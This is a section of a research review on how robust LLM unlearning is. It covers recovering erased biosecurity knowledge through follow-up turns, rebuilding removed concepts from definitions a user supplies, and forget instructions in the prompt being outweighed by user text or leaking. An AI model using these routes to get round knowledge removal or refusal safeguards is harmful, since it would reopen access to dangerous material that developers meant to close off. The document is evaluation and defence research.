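### Follow-up questions and longer conversations

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested edited versions of Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B on WMDP. In one condition, they asked the model to reconsider its answer without saying whether it was right. In another, they told the model when its answer was wrong and made it choose from the remaining three options. The table gives Llama's accuracy in per cent. The last column is its score on MMLU, the general exam, with no earlier conversation.

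| | Biology, first answer | Biology, after reconsidering | Biology, wrong option excluded | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.1 | 57.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 75.7 | 24.8 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 25.7 | 48.0 | 75.3 | 26.8 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 70.2 | 27.7 |
| NPO, retain training | 25.4 | 52.8 | 70.9 | 30.0 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 53.8 | 55.2 |
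| (Guessing) | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

The request to reconsider gives the model no information about the answer, yet it doubled the accuracy of the model unlearned with NPO and retain training, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. The larger gains in the third column are weaker evidence, because excluding a wrong option raises even a guesser's score to 50 per cent.

Gradient ascent and NPO had reduced Llama's MMLU scores almost to the level of guessing on every subject, so the edits had not made it forget biology in particular. They may mainly have damaged its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and a second turn partly worked around that damage. The recoveries are good evidence that the knowledge survived, but little evidence of how well a more selective edit would withstand a second turn.

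RMU was selective, and changing the prompt recovered barely any of the knowledge it targeted. However, when told that an answer was wrong, the RMU version of Llama changed it only 18 per cent of the time, while the original model almost always did. Pan and Wang call this rigidity rather than erasure. Deeb and Roger's tests support this view, since retraining recovered most of what RMU had hidden. Failure to recover knowledge by changing the prompt is therefore weak evidence that it was removed.

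Ordinary conversation had smaller effects. Pan and Wang put five earlier questions, with the model's answers and corrections, before the real one. The largest rise in biology scores was from 25 to 35 per cent, for Zephyr unlearned with NPO and a penalty. Earlier questions about sociology helped Llama about as much as questions about biosecurity, so the familiar format probably mattered more than the subject. Five fixed examples with correct answers raised another Zephyr model's score from 25 to 38 per cent.

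After RMU was used to make Llama forget biosecurity information, asking the model five biosecurity questions reduced its MMLU accuracy from 55 to 23 per cent. Mentioning the forgotten subject could therefore make the model less accurate for the rest of a harmless conversation.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even perfect removal would not control what a model can do. Suppose a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger to stop a model from reasoning about tigers. The model still has the concept of a cat, as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for other things, such as zebras. A user can define a new word as a big, striped cat and ask about that. Removing the simpler concepts too would damage the model's knowledge of zebras.

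In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and X̂ is the forbidden material. The claim is that the right prompt gives

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂).

They apply the argument to dangerous subjects such as weapons, where a user might supply a missing definition and have the model combine it with ordinary chemistry. Since this would work on a model that had never seen the forbidden material, no unlearning method can prevent it. They conclude that developers also need to filter queries and answers, and they expect filters to have limits too.

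The argument is sound for controlling outputs, but the paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how much information a user would have to supply. The problem is serious if the model can work out the rest from a single definition, but less so if the user has to paste in the whole procedure, because the model then adds little.

A model that repeats a birthplace given in the prompt is only copying it, so the answer doesn't show whether the birthplace was erased from the model. Shumailov and colleagues accept this limit and explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy. To separate copying from information the model retained, a researcher can give the same prompt to a model retrained without that information. Only the difference between the two models' answers can count as leftover knowledge.

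Cong and colleagues report the numbers for such a comparison, though they present the test as an attack. Before each of 40 questions about forgotten TOFU authors, they gave the model two other true answers about the same author. The original model's word overlap with the correct answer was 0.51, and the retrained model's was 0.41. The model unlearned with SimNPO scored 0.49, which suggests leftover knowledge, while the one unlearned with NPO scored 0.31.

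EASE, the paper's own method of subtracting logits, scored 0.24. The paper treats the lowest score as the best, but a model never trained on text about these authors scored 0.41. Retrained models in *GUARD* scored about the same with no facts supplied, so ordinary wording probably accounts for much of this overlap. Judged against the 0.41 baseline, EASE and NPO scored too low.

### Using forgotten facts on request

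Peng and colleagues hold that when forgotten material is protected but harmless, a model should still be able to use it if a user supplies it. For example, someone might have their record deleted from a model and later paste it into a prompt to get help with a form, or a reader might ask about a chapter of a book they own. A model retrained without the data could presumably read such a passage like any other, so if an edited model can't, the edit has removed more than the data.

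Six methods that edit weights, not including task vectors, were tested on TOFU's 5 per cent task. Each question was asked once on its own and once with the answer in the prompt. All six methods made models less able to use the supplied answer. For example, when asked where the invented author Hina Ameen grew up, a model unlearned with NPO answered Tokyo, even though the prompt included a passage giving the answer as Karachi.

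Their remedy adds a third term to the training objective, next to the usual terms for forgetting and retaining:

λ_c · KL( p_edited(· | q, c) ‖ p_original(· | q, c) ),

where q is a question and c is a passage containing its answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The term applies only when the passage is present, so the edited model learns to read the fact as the original did without being rewarded for recalling it. The table shows how often a language model acting as judge accepted the answers, from 0 to 1. UNDIAL, the third method, trains the model towards adjusted probabilities for the forget set.

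| Model and method | Fact not supplied, standard | Fact not supplied, with new term | Fact supplied, standard | Fact supplied, with new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

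The improvement is very large for RMU, with almost no loss of forgetting. With NPO, both models recalled slightly more without help, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in some settings.

When the removed knowledge is dangerous, RMU's inability to use supplied facts becomes an advantage, because it blocks the route that Shumailov and colleagues describe. The right behaviour therefore depends on why the material was removed, and a developer who handles both privacy requests and weapons research may need different methods for them.

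Prompt methods can also keep a model from using information that the user supplies. A model told to act as if it had never heard of someone may ignore a passage about that person, and a refusal rule that matches the subject will probably block a request even when the user has supplied every fact in it.

### Instructions that compete with other text or leak

An edit to the weights stays in place whatever the user types, but a forget instruction is only text in the same prompt as the user's message, which normally comes later. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that later text often has more influence on a model, and offer this as one reason their key-word phrase works at the end of a question. A user's message could outweigh the instruction for the same reason, especially in a long conversation where the instruction is far back. Thaker and colleagues assumed in their tests that users never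 try to get round the instructions, so their results don't measure how well the instructions withstand such attempts.

Changed labels may be even easier to disturb, because the method depends on having the right number of correct examples, and labelled examples in a user's message change that balance.

If the model follows the user's text over the instruction to forget, it can give the original answer in full, because it still has the knowledge. Takashiro and colleagues found that a model may compute the answer even while withholding it. ICCU removes part of this risk by having separate software issue the refusal, since the conversation cannot change fixed code. But ICCU still uses a model to check whether a query matches a rule, and the user's wording could affect the result.

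The instruction may also leak, as the records in a changed-label prompt may. How much a leak reveals depends on the design. A permanent list of names would expose everyone who had asked for deletion, whereas ICCU would expose at most three rules per query. A general instruction about weapons would reveal very little.

Shumailov and colleagues point out that, even without a leak, a malicious user can infer which chemical recipes are worth pursuing when a model refuses to describe one. They also cite evidence that privacy protections, including unlearning, can increase leakage, so editing the weights doesn't avoid the problem entirely. But edited weights contain no readable list of names. Appearing on such a list could be worse for a private person than the original exposure, because anyone who reads it learns whom to look up.
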